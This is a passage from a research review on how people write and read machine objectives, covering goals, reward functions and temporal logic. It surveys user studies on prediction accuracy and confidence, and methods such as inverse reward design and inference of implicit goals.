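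The coefficient didn't save people much work either. Those who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that learns the weights directly from the 148 comparisons. Its agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, not significantly different from the result for people who had the coefficient. With the simulation's standard reward function, agents landed successfully every time.

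### Building a reward function from questions

In August 2026, Shi and Knox published a framework meant to let non-experts build a reward function that respects a given ordering of behaviours. They support parts of it with mathematical arguments but have not tested it with people.

The first step is to ask why each objective matters until only the fundamental ones remain. In Hungry Thirsty, someone might start with avoiding hunger and avoiding thirst. But thirst matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat, so avoiding hunger is the only fundamental objective. Asking why thirst matters could have prevented the most common mistake in the experts' reward functions.

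Next, the person finds measurable outcomes that represent these objectives, and an algorithm chooses the cheapest set that covers them. If one outcome causes another, measuring the cause may be enough. This requires knowing what causes what, and a poor measure can still mislead the machine. One of the paper's examples uses peak acceleration to represent collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a collision would also score badly.

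The last step sets the weights through a series of choices between hypothetical outcomes. Each choice rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a navigation system's weight on time depends on how much a driver would pay to save a minute, which is between nothing and $1. If the driver would pay $5 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents. Ten such questions narrow the range to about a tenth of a cent.

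The reward function will respect the person's ordering if a weighted sum of the chosen outcomes can express that ordering and the person answers every question correctly. Shi and Knox emphasise that the answers can never conflict, because the method skips questions that earlier answers have already settled. For the same reason, it can't detect a mistake. A driver who answers one question wrongly rules out the correct weights for good. In other recent work, such as *R^2E* (2026), language models write the reward functions instead.

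### Why experts failed where other people often succeeded

The participants in Rani's main study, most of whom were not experts, wrote 47% of their reward functions correctly. The experts in Hungry Thirsty also had a success rate of 47%, but their task was much harder, so the equal rates don't mean that training is useless.

Rani's participants filled in a larger table, but their tasks were short and had no loops, so unnecessary points usually did no harm. In Hungry Thirsty, by contrast, an agent can collect 0.3 points for drinking water on each of 200 steps, or 60 points in total.

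The experts were also graded more strictly. Their reward functions had to work for all 12 placements of food and water, while those of Rani's participants had to work from only one starting state. In the easiest placements, 83% of the experts' reward functions were correct, which is the fairer figure to compare with Rani's 47%.

The experts also had to make their agents learn, whereas Rani's participants only had to specify the task. The experts had an hour to train an agent and could earn a bonus for its performance, so they had reason to add points that would speed up learning even if those points changed the task. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it. The first can then be a fixed standard for judging the second.

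None of these studies gave experts and non-experts the same task, so they don't show how much expertise helps.

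## How accurately people predict behaviour from a goal or a reward function

Someone may have to check what an objective will make a machine do before the machine acts on it. Rani and colleagues tested how accurately people can predict this in a separate study with 15 new participants. Each participant saw a correct goal and a correct reward function for each of the three domains, and for each one chose which of three videos showed what the machine would do.

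Participants chose the right video for 42 of 45 goals (93.3%) and 41 of 45 reward functions (91.1%). Rani and colleagues had expected people to interpret goals more accurately, but the difference was not significant. Participants rated mental demand at 6.3 out of 20 for goals and 7.0 for reward functions, and took an average of 83 seconds for goals and 91 for reward functions. Neither of these differences was significant.

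Thirteen of the 15 participants (86.7%) still found it easier to predict behaviour from goals, and 12 found goals more intuitive. Participants also reported slightly less effort and better performance with goals. Both differences are significant at the 0.05 level in the paper's tests, but neither would be if each person's three differences were identical, the worst case described for the main study.

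### Why near-perfect scores don't make the two forms equal

Participants gave only seven wrong answers in total. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, calculated from these counts, runs from 10 percentage points in favour of reward functions to 15 points in favour of goals. Goals could therefore be considerably easier to read without this study detecting it.

Guessing also contributed some correct answers. If people know the answer in a share k of cases and otherwise pick one of the three videos at random, the share of correct answers is

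k + (1 − k) / 3.

On that assumption, participants knew the answer for 90% of the goals and 87% of the reward functions. If they could always rule out one video before guessing, the figures fall to 87% and 82%.

The bigger problem is that the test was too easy. On simple tasks, people can score above 90% with either form of objective, even if one form becomes much harder to read as tasks grow.

The three videos may also have allowed shortcuts. With a goal, a person could compare the listed facts with the end of each video and ignore everything else, and with a reward function, they only had to find the video that earned the most points. The formal prediction problem is harder because it requires judging whether a behaviour is the best of all possible behaviours, including ones the person hasn't seen.

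In the suitcase task with 10 points for each pick-up and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the robot scores highest by picking the suitcase up and putting it down for ever. If none of the three videos showed that loop, a reader would correctly choose delivery as the best of the three without finding out that the reward function fails. This couldn't happen in the study, because its domains had no loops.

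Participants also saw only correct objectives, whereas someone checking an objective in practice needs to notice when it is wrong. Many writers in the main study included intermediate facts in their goals, which can make a goal impossible. For example, a robot can't finish with the suitcase both in its hand and on the floor at B. The reading study didn't test whether readers notice such errors.

A harder test would include faulty objectives and offer "no plan exists" as an answer. The wrong videos would need to be only slightly wrong. They could show a run that reaches the right final state by a longer route, for a goal, or one that collects points sooner but earns fewer overall, for a reward function. Participants would also need to know the discount factor, since the best behaviour can depend on it. Asking them to describe the behaviour themselves would remove the help that the videos give.

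A study would need about 330 independent answers for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 65% accuracy. Rani and colleagues collected 45 answers from 15 people.

Participants in the main study wrote more than half of their objectives incorrectly in both forms, but they had many more ways to go wrong than readers did. Seven facts can form 128 different goals, while a reader chose from three videos. The writers' error rate therefore doesn't show by itself that reading is much easier than writing.

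### Reading goals that involve time and order

Research on linear temporal logic allows a fairer comparison of reading and writing. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements such as "eventually the suitcase is at B". Engineers use it to check software and to give robots tasks that a plain goal can't express. Its main operators are "always", "eventually", "until" and "next", which refers to the next moment.

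Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic and nobody in the audience noticed. They first collected common errors from 90 students, then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who talked aloud as they worked. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

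Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students talking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People made about twice as many errors when they wrote formulas as when they read them. Both tasks required people to produce their own answers, so multiple-choice options can't explain the gap. But the sentences and formulas were not matched pairs, so some of the difference may come from the particular questions.

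The translations may also make formulas look easier to read than they are. Someone can turn "Red until Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" by copying its words, without knowing what it means. Greenman and colleagues therefore also showed people a formula with a sequence of lights and asked whether the sequence satisfied it. They found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 answers.

One of the formulas to translate was "(Red until Blue) and always Red". In this logic, "Red until Blue" means that Blue must come on at some point and Red must be on at every moment until then. Red may then stay on or go off. The whole formula therefore means that Red is always on and Blue comes on at least once.

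Many readers think "until" allows Blue never to come on. On that reading, the first half of the formula adds nothing, and the whole formula means that Red is always on. Greenman and colleagues report this misconception in half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 who talked aloud, and two of the researchers. Others think Red has to go off when Blue comes on, which would make the formula contradict itself.

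Both mistakes come naturally from English. A person who says "wait here until I come back" hasn't promised to return, and the listener will probably stop waiting when they do. Someone might similarly tell a robot to stay in the kitchen until a visitor leaves. Written with the logic's "until", this instruction also requires the visitor to leave, which the robot can't guarantee. A planner could then report that the task is impossible, although the person sees nothing wrong with it.

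Some readers also interpret a formula as if it began with "always". The formula "if Red is on, Red is on three steps later" applies only to the first moment of a sequence unless "always" comes before it, but four researchers and four of the 11 students who talked aloud read it as a rule for every moment.

### Checking every behaviour that a specification allows

In the questions about sequences, people judged one sequence at a time, but someone approving a robot's instructions has to consider everything the robot might do under them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

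The participants read specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and time windows to the operators above. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red agents, which stood still. For each starting position and specification, participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
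- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plan satisfies the specification but loses the game.

Each person judged 30 cases from a pool of 60 and earned money for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every plan satisfying them wins, so someone who judged every specification valid would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

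Participants judged the specification valid more often than invalid, both when it was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

A person who does this checks whether an objective is correct but not whether it is underspecified. Participants in the study by Rani and colleagues had no reason to look for alternatives, because exactly one of the three videos was right.

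Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed the yes-or-no answers collected by Greenman and colleagues. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, in which the sequences did not satisfy the formula.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. More complex specifications were not significantly harder, though all of those in the study were fairly short.

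Part of the difficulty may have come from the game rather than the logic. To answer correctly, participants had to understand the specification and then imagine the possible routes across the grid. The study did not test route-finding separately, so the 45% score measures both skills together.

Few other researchers have tested such claims. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that describe formal specifications as interpretable, and none included an experiment in which people other than the authors tried to interpret a specification.

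One suggestion is to show people example runs next to each specification. Participants' answers suggest that the choice of example would matter a great deal. A winning run could confirm the belief that a faulty specification is fine, whereas a run that satisfies the specification and still loses would show the fault directly.

### Reading the weights in a reward function

Reward functions raise a similar problem, because a person can understand every number in one and still not know what the machine will do. Many reward functions are linear, meaning they multiply each feature of a situation by a weight and add the results. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute of travel and 5 for each crowded corridor. It would lose 12 points on a quiet 12-minute route and 13 on an 8-minute route through one crowded corridor, so it takes the quiet route. If the penalty for crowds were 3,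 it would lose 11 points on the shorter route and take that one.

Someone who remembers only that crowds have more weight than minutes can't tell these two cases apart. A test of how well people understand a reward function should therefore measure separately whether they know the weights and whether they can predict the behaviour.

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out to compare ways of explaining linear reward functions. They considered situations where only the person knows the true reward function and the robot has to learn it. If the robot can explain what it has learned so far, the person can correct it. They noted that nobody had comprehensively compared explanation methods across types of domain, or proposed a comprehensive way to assess whether people understand a reward function.

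Sanneman and Shah propose a set of tests and measures for this purpose, and a way to describe how complex a domain is. They also outline an experiment to find out which kinds of explanation work best at different levels of complexity. They later published an empirical study of reward explanations, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites.

Complexity matters even in the Hungry Thirsty grid world, where the practitioners tested by Muslimani and colleagues picked the better of two reward functions only 65% of the time without help. The mostly untrained participants in Rani's study got 91% right with three options. Hungry Thirsty is harder because a reader has to work out totals over 200 steps, which are hard to see in the table, so the gap doesn't show that training makes people worse at reading reward functions.

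### Working backwards from behaviour to the goal

Sometimes a person has to infer a machine's reward function from its behaviour. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people do this. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) develops ways to show people why a trained agent acts as it does.

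Four agents learned to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward function. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that those pills make edible. The third earned points for every moment it stayed alive, and the fourth lost points for staying alive, so it tried to die quickly. The paper calls these four reward functions "goals".

The 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four aims the agent had. An answer was correct if it matched the reward function used in training, and random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

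| What the person saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The video was the only explanation that brought accuracy clearly above chance for all four aims. With the chart of expected rewards, people were right about half the time for the agent whose aim was to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three, they did little better than guessing. In principle, the chart could also reveal the agent whose aim was to survive, since it earned the same half point at every step, but most people evidently couldn't work out an agent's aim from its rewards.

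Even with the video, people made many mistakes about the agent's aim. When the aim was to eat dots, they often thought the agent was after pills and ghosts. An agent can eat plenty of dots on its way to a pill, so a short clip may fit both aims. Towers and colleagues also point out that their agents sometimes played badly, which would make their aims harder for anyone to recognise. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions.

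### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The next table groups their ratings and gives the share of correct answers in each group, calculated from the published counts for each explanation.

| Confidence | All explanations | Video | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or very confident | 38% of 859 | 57% of 271 | 29% of 588 |
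| Neutral | 33% of 468 | 49% of 92 | 29% of 376 |
| Unconfident or very unconfident | 29% of 273 | 38% of 37 | 28% of 236 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, and most of those answers were wrong. With the video, confidence was somewhat informative about whether an answer was right. With the other three explanations combined, confident answers were right almost exactly as often as unconfident ones.

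Participants' sense of understanding was also a poor guide to accuracy. They gave the video and the description of the next action similar ratings for helping them understand the agent's goal (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), but accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with the video.

The capture-the-flag study had a similar result. Participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but Siu and colleagues call the difference operationally negligible. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference in confidence. Participants also tended to prefer specifications in English text, but were no more accurate with them.

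The 13 people who found behaviour easier to predict from goals were presumably describing their experience accurately. But a format that feels easier to read may not lead to fewer mistakes, and on a difficult task it could make people less likely to check their answers.

### Objectives in plain language

People don't have to learn a notation to read an objective written in plain language. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) tested how people read objectives such as "Increase response length and verbosity". Their software produces these descriptions by comparing successive versions of a language model during training and looking for changes that explain the model's rewards.

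One study collected 400 judgments from 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each judgment, a participant read an objective, a scoring guide and some examples, then scored a language model's response on that objective. Another language model scored the same responses. The correlation between the human and model scores was 0.50, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

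Squaring the correlation gives 0.25, so a straight-line prediction from the model's scores would account for about a quarter of the variation in people's scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that their automatic check partially captures whether people can interpret an objective. The study had no correct answers and measured only agreement between a person and a machine. The paper gives no figure for how well people agreed with each other, so the moderate correlation could come from vague objectives, differences between people or the model's own errors.

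A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a person always gave three points fewer than the model, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Yet Chen and colleagues define an objective as interpretable if the average gap between its scores and a person's is small.

In another study, 20 people made a further 400 judgments in the opposite direction, from behaviour to objective. Participants saw four examples of how a model's responses changed during training and chose the objective that best described the change. They picked the intended objective 39.9% of the time when the software selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

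Some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the three incorrect options from the same examples, and these were meant to be plausible. An incorrect option could therefore describe a real change in the responses, other than the one the software had found.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

The results are not comparable, so they cannot be used to rank goals, reward functions and temporal logic, even though the percentages are highest for goals and reward functions and near the lowest for temporal logic. The formula used earlier for three videos can be adapted to remove the effect of guessing when there are more or fewer options, but this does not make the results comparable.

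| Study | Options | Correct | After removing guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues, goals | 3 | 93.3% | 90% |
| Rani and colleagues, reward functions | 3 | 91.1% | 87% |
| Siu and colleagues | 3 | 45% | 18% |
| Towers and colleagues, video | 4 | 53.0% | 37% |
| Chen and colleagues, selected examples | 4 | 39.9% | 20% |

The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random. In the capture-the-flag study they leaned towards "valid", which was right half the time, so the 18% has no clear meaning. The difficulty of a multiple-choice question also depends on its wrong options. Replacing two obviously wrong videos with near misses could lower the scores in Rani's study even if the goals and reward functions stayed the same.

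The questions also differ in whether people are sure to have enough information to answer them. A correct goal or reward function, together with the rules of the domain, determines which of the three videos is right, so someone who reasoned perfectly would score 100%. A few seconds of Ms. Pacman may not be enough to identify the agent's aim, and nobody knows how well even perfect reasoning would do.

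Scores can vary widely with the type of question, even when the language and the readers stay the same. Siu and colleagues cite an earlier study of students on a course about Z, another formal specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. A 26-point gap between two studies could therefore come from the difficulty of their questions rather than the form of the objective.

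Comparisons within a study are safer, because the readers and the type of question stay the same. Only Rani and colleagues compared goals and reward functions in this way, and their test was too easy to show whether one is harder to read than the other.

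## Reading a stated objective as evidence of what the person meant

Planners and value iteration both take an objective literally, even when that makes a robot pick up and put down a suitcase forever. A human assistant given the same instructions would probably work out that the suitcase should go to B. Some researchers want machines to do the same, so they have the machine treat the written goal or reward function as evidence of what the person wants and act on its best guess.

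The case for this is strongest if people don't mean their points literally in the first place.

### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people give rewards to create an incentive or to show a learner what is right. Someone who gives a dog a biscuit for every step towards the house may expect the dog to conclude that these steps are correct. But a dog that only wants biscuits would walk back and forth on the path to earn more biscuits and never go in.

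Ho and colleagues describe two kinds of learner mathematically. A reward-maximising learner chooses the actions with the highest discounted total, like the machines in the earlier experiments. An action-signalling learner uses the feedback to infer the target policy π*, which is the behaviour the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × product over all steps of P(feedback | state, action, π*).

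Praise for a step makes every policy that includes the step more probable. This learner ignores how often it could collect the praise.

The task used a three-by-three grid. A path led up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and the other four tiles were a garden. The dog had to reach the house by going up twice and right twice, without entering the garden. It could also go up twice, right once, and then down through the garden and back to the start. If correct moves earn 1 point and incorrect ones lose 1, repeating that loop forever is worth 4.1 points at a discount factor of 0.9, while going home is worth 3.4.

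In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of them included at least one loop of steps that a dog would gain overall by repeating. Ho and colleagues checked this result against each person's own view of how much praise makes up for a scolding. The six-step loop earned 1.20 points on average, where the largest single reward was 1.

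Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog that maximised reward could have collected praise by pacing up and down the path.

People may have overlooked the loops because no dog took more than one step, so in the next experiments participants trained a single dog over several simulated days. The dog's progress was programmed in advance, but participants believed their teaching was working. After two days of perfect behaviour, the dog walked the six-step loop, and 37 people gave it 0.67 points on average. When 41 other people saw seven perfect days first, the average was 0.19, not significantly different from zero. They still rewarded the correct steps along the way, but less than at the start.

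The evidence for this loop weakens with longer training. People may have been removing the incentive, or they may praise less once a dog knows its task. In a third set of experiments, participants trained algorithms that actually learned from their feedback. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as communication. A follow-up, *Punishment*, reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates something.

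Nobody in these experiments wrote a reward function, and people may behave differently when training a dog than when programming a machine. But most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues also chose points by judging how good each state was, although they knew that the agent would maximise the total. They seem to have used the numbers more to tell the agent about the states than to give it incentives.

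### What the designer had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to interpret a reward function, based on the assumption that people choose reward functions that work well in the environments they are thinking of. A reward function is then good evidence of what the person wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they didn't consider. The divide-and-conquer method that Ratner and colleagues tested relies on the same idea.

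In their model, reward functions are linear, with features such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The designer has true weights w* in mind but writes down the weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the designer's environment M̃. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

The product w* · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written weights produce. The number β measures the designer's skill. At 0, the designer is equally likely to write anything, and at high values the designer almost always writes one of the best options. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

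P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written.

A designer who has only dirt and grass in mind might write a reward function that gives 10 points for reaching a target and subtracts 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell the robot crosses. The function has no term for lava, so lava cells subtract nothing. On the designer's map, the robot can reach the target over six dirt cells or four grass cells. The dirt route scores 4 and the grass route scores −2, so the robot takes the dirt route.

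Suppose the true penalty is either 1 or 3 for grass and either 0 or 20 for lava, that all four combinations are equally likely at first, and that the designer could have written any of them. Let β be 0.5.

- If grass really costs 3, the dirt route is better by 6 points. The designer then writes 3 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.95.
- If grass really costs 1, the grass route is better by 2 points. The designer then writes 3 with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

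The probability that the true penalty for grass is 3 therefore rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27) = 78%. But the probability that the true penalty for lava is 20 stays at 50%, because the designer's map has no lava and the robot would have behaved the same way whatever the designer had written about lava.

Now the robot gets a new map, where it can either cross three dirt cells and one lava cell or go around the lava by crossing seven dirt cells.

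| Route | Reward as written | If lava costs 20 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 7 | −13 | −3 |
| Around it | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that takes the reward function literally drives through the lava, while one that uses the average goes around it. But the average depends on the initial belief. If the second robot had started with only a 10% probability that lava subtracts 20 points, the lava route would average 5 points and the robot would take it.

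Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot more cautious by having it sample plausible reward functions and choose the route whose lowest score under any of them is highest. The robot then avoids the lava as long as at least one sampled function penalizes lava.

This rule needs a fixed point of comparison, because adding a constant to a single reward function can change which route has the better worst case. If the robot scores each route relative to the lava route, the lava route scores 0 under both reward functions, while the detour scores −4 if lava is harmless and 16 if it costs 20. The lava route then has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several points of comparison, and the robot's average behaviour in the designer's environment worked best. In the example, this subtracts 4 from every score, so the robot still takes the detour.

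"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated world called Lavaland, with no lava on the training maps and 5% lava on the test maps. Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They also did so when they had no feature for lava and saw only 50 sensor readings per cell. The task became much harder when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

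The study had no human designers. In the simpler tests the researchers picked the written reward functions at random, and in the others they set the values themselves. The study therefore shows that the method can handle a forgotten terrain type, but it doesn't test whether people's mistakes follow the formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, along with bad ones.

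The method could help with the loops that were missing from the study by Rani and colleagues. Suppose a designer gives points for picking up a suitcase in a world where the robot can do so only once. If the robot later worked where it could pick up the suitcase repeatedly, the method would take into account that the designer had never had to decide what a second pickup was worth.

### When the person is wrong about the world

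The designer in the lava example forgot something but understood the original map. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider people who misunderstand the world. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor wants the robot to reach the safe state but has confused the switches, so the reward function leads the robot to the unsafe one.

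Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a person wants as a set of expectations about how often the robot should be in certain states. For example, "never enter the unsafe state" sets the frequency of that state to 0. People accept a reward function if every behaviour they think it could produce meets all their expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model of the world fails to meet one of those expectations. This is stricter than Rani and colleagues' definition, which allows ties.

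Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the person and right for the robot. In their example, the supervisor accepts a reward function only if it favours the switch the supervisor believes is safe. But that switch leads to the unsafe state, so the robot needs a reward function that favours the other one. They conclude that this rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for a single reward function that fits both the intended and the actual environment.

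That conclusion is too broad, because the proof depends on what can earn points. Their formalism gives points for taking an action in a state, and in the example the robot can't act after pressing a switch, so the reward function can only assign one number to each switch. If it could give points for arriving in the safe state, one reward function would work in both models. The robot would press a different switch from the one the supervisor expected, but it would end up where the supervisor wanted.

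The example also shows when to give a machine an instruction and when to describe what is valuable. An instruction such as "press the left switch" works if the person knows what the switches do, while a description such as "the safe state is good" works if the robot knows. The description also remains useful in another room with different switches, where the person would have to give a new instruction. But a description has to cover everything that matters. A robot that knows only that dirt is better than grass may still drive into lava, whereas the instruction "take the northern path" could keep it out.

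Mechergui and Sreedharan want the robot to infer the person's expectations from the reward function and ask questions where necessary. It should then meet those expectations in the real world or recognise that it can't. They explain that people don't simply list their expectations because the list could be very long, and because people leave out things they wrongly believe are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

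### Goals that seem to go without saying

People also leave out things they believe are inevitable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they want to see. The machine sends them by metro, which achieves the stated goal, but the tourist misses the centre.

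The method looks for bottlenecks, states that every path to the goal must pass through. A bottleneck in the person's model of the world may be something they want but saw no need to mention. To test whether a bridge is a bottleneck, the software can give 1 point for reaching the museum and −2 for crossing the bridge. If the best plan still has a positive value, it reaches the museum without crossing the bridge, so the bridge is not a bottleneck.

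The machine doesn't need an exact model of what the person believes. It can collect the bottlenecks from many possible models and check which of them a single plan can include. If one plan can include them all, the machine asks the person nothing. Otherwise it first asks about the bottlenecks it can't reach at all, such as a closed gate. If the tourist wants to pass through the gate, the machine can report that no suitable plan exists. If the tourist doesn't care about it, the machine removes it from the list.

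Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about unreachable bottlenecks first is an optimal strategy, but the strategy is designed mainly to reduce the number of questions. If the machine can include the river and the centre, it will do so without asking, even if the tourist only wants to reach the museum quickly.

The method also assumes that people always answer correctly. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Tulli and colleagues explain that people don't have to list their unstated goals in advance, only recognise them when the machine asks. Recognising them is much easier, but people who don't know the metro exists may have trouble judging what they would give up by taking it.

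If a person leaves out an inevitable step, or lets Distill, the interface by Li and Porfirio, delete a redundant one, the plan may no longer include that step once another route becomes available.

A machine could also reinterpret goals that specify too much. Suppose someone writes "the suitcase is at B" and "the robot is holding the suitcase", which can't both be true at the same time in the suitcase world. If the planner finds no plan, it could interpret the goal as requiring each fact to be true only at some point, and deliver the suitcase to B.

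About 28 of the 37 wrong goals in Rani's main study contained facts that didn't belong in a goal. If reading these goals as evidence of what the person meant had corrected all of them, about 36 of the 45 goals would have worked, or 80% instead of 18%. The 80% is an upper limit, since some of these goals may also have had other faults.

### Robots that name what they are unsure about

A machine can also ask about the part of the task it doesn't understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with a robot that learns a reward function from demonstrations. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a mug may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pay no attention to its distance from a laptop. The robot then can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't thinking about it.

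The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the mug is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies a lot, the person probably wasn't controlling the distance. The robot says it is unsure how to handle the distance and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for everything else.

In the May study, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. They knew that the mug had to stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. For each of three kinds of request, everyone gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The reward scores in the table are scaled so that 1 is the gap between the best and worst paths in the test set. The NASA Task Load Index measures workload.

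| Request for more demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot first shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives, but only by about 2% of the scale. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

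The improvement also depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it gave equal weight to all the demonstrations from the naming condition, the change was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that naming the feature improves the demonstrations enough to matter by itself. Naming the feature does give the robot a reason to assume that the person was paying attention to it, and making this assumption changed the result from a small loss to a small gain.

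In October, the same team published a study with stronger results, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). People chose between two simulated paths instead of guiding the robot again. The study varied whether the robot discarded what it had learned about the poorly taught feature before asking questions, and whether it told the person which feature to focus on. It did each in half of the conditions. Twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks in every condition.

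Discarding the old belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the reward function that the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. The effect sizes are very large (partial eta squared of 0.92 for discarding the old belief and 0.87 for naming the feature), but they reflect how consistent the effects were across the 12 people, not how much better the robot would behave in practice.

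Naming the feature also reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. It did not significantly change how well people felt they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people's rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

In both studies, the robot always named the right feature. The researchers also told people what to aim for, so the results show how well people can pass on an aim they already know. People who haven't decided how close a mug may come to a laptop might find the same questions harder.

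### When inference does worse than literal reading

A robot that guesses what a person meant needs a model of how people make mistakes. If the model is wrong, the guess can be worse than the literal reading.

The model includes a belief about what the designer had in mind. In the lava example, the robot knew that the designer's map had no lava. Suppose it instead wrongly believes that the designer tested the reward function on the new map. A designer who knew that lava should carry a penalty of 20 would then almost never have written a penalty of 0, because the robot would have driven straight into the lava during the test. With the same β and the same initial belief, the probability that the penalty should be 20 falls from 50% to 0.04%. The robot drives into the lava, as a robot that takes the reward function literally does, but it is almost certain that the designer wanted this, so it has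 no reason to ask.

The opposite mistake makes a robot too cautious. If the unfamiliar terrain is harmless gravel, the literal robot scores 7, while the cautious one takes the detour and scores 3. With the numbers in the example, a robot that always goes around does better on average only if the terrain is dangerous in more than one case in five.

More seriously, people sometimes write reward functions that fail even in the environment they have in mind. More than half of the experts in Hungry Thirsty did so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is relatively simple and does not allow for systematic bias.

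Suppose the expert who gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty had in mind a layout with food nine steps from the water. An agent that took the reward function literally would stay at the water in that layout. An agent that uses inverse reward design would infer from this that someone who wanted it to eat would probably not have written such a reward function.

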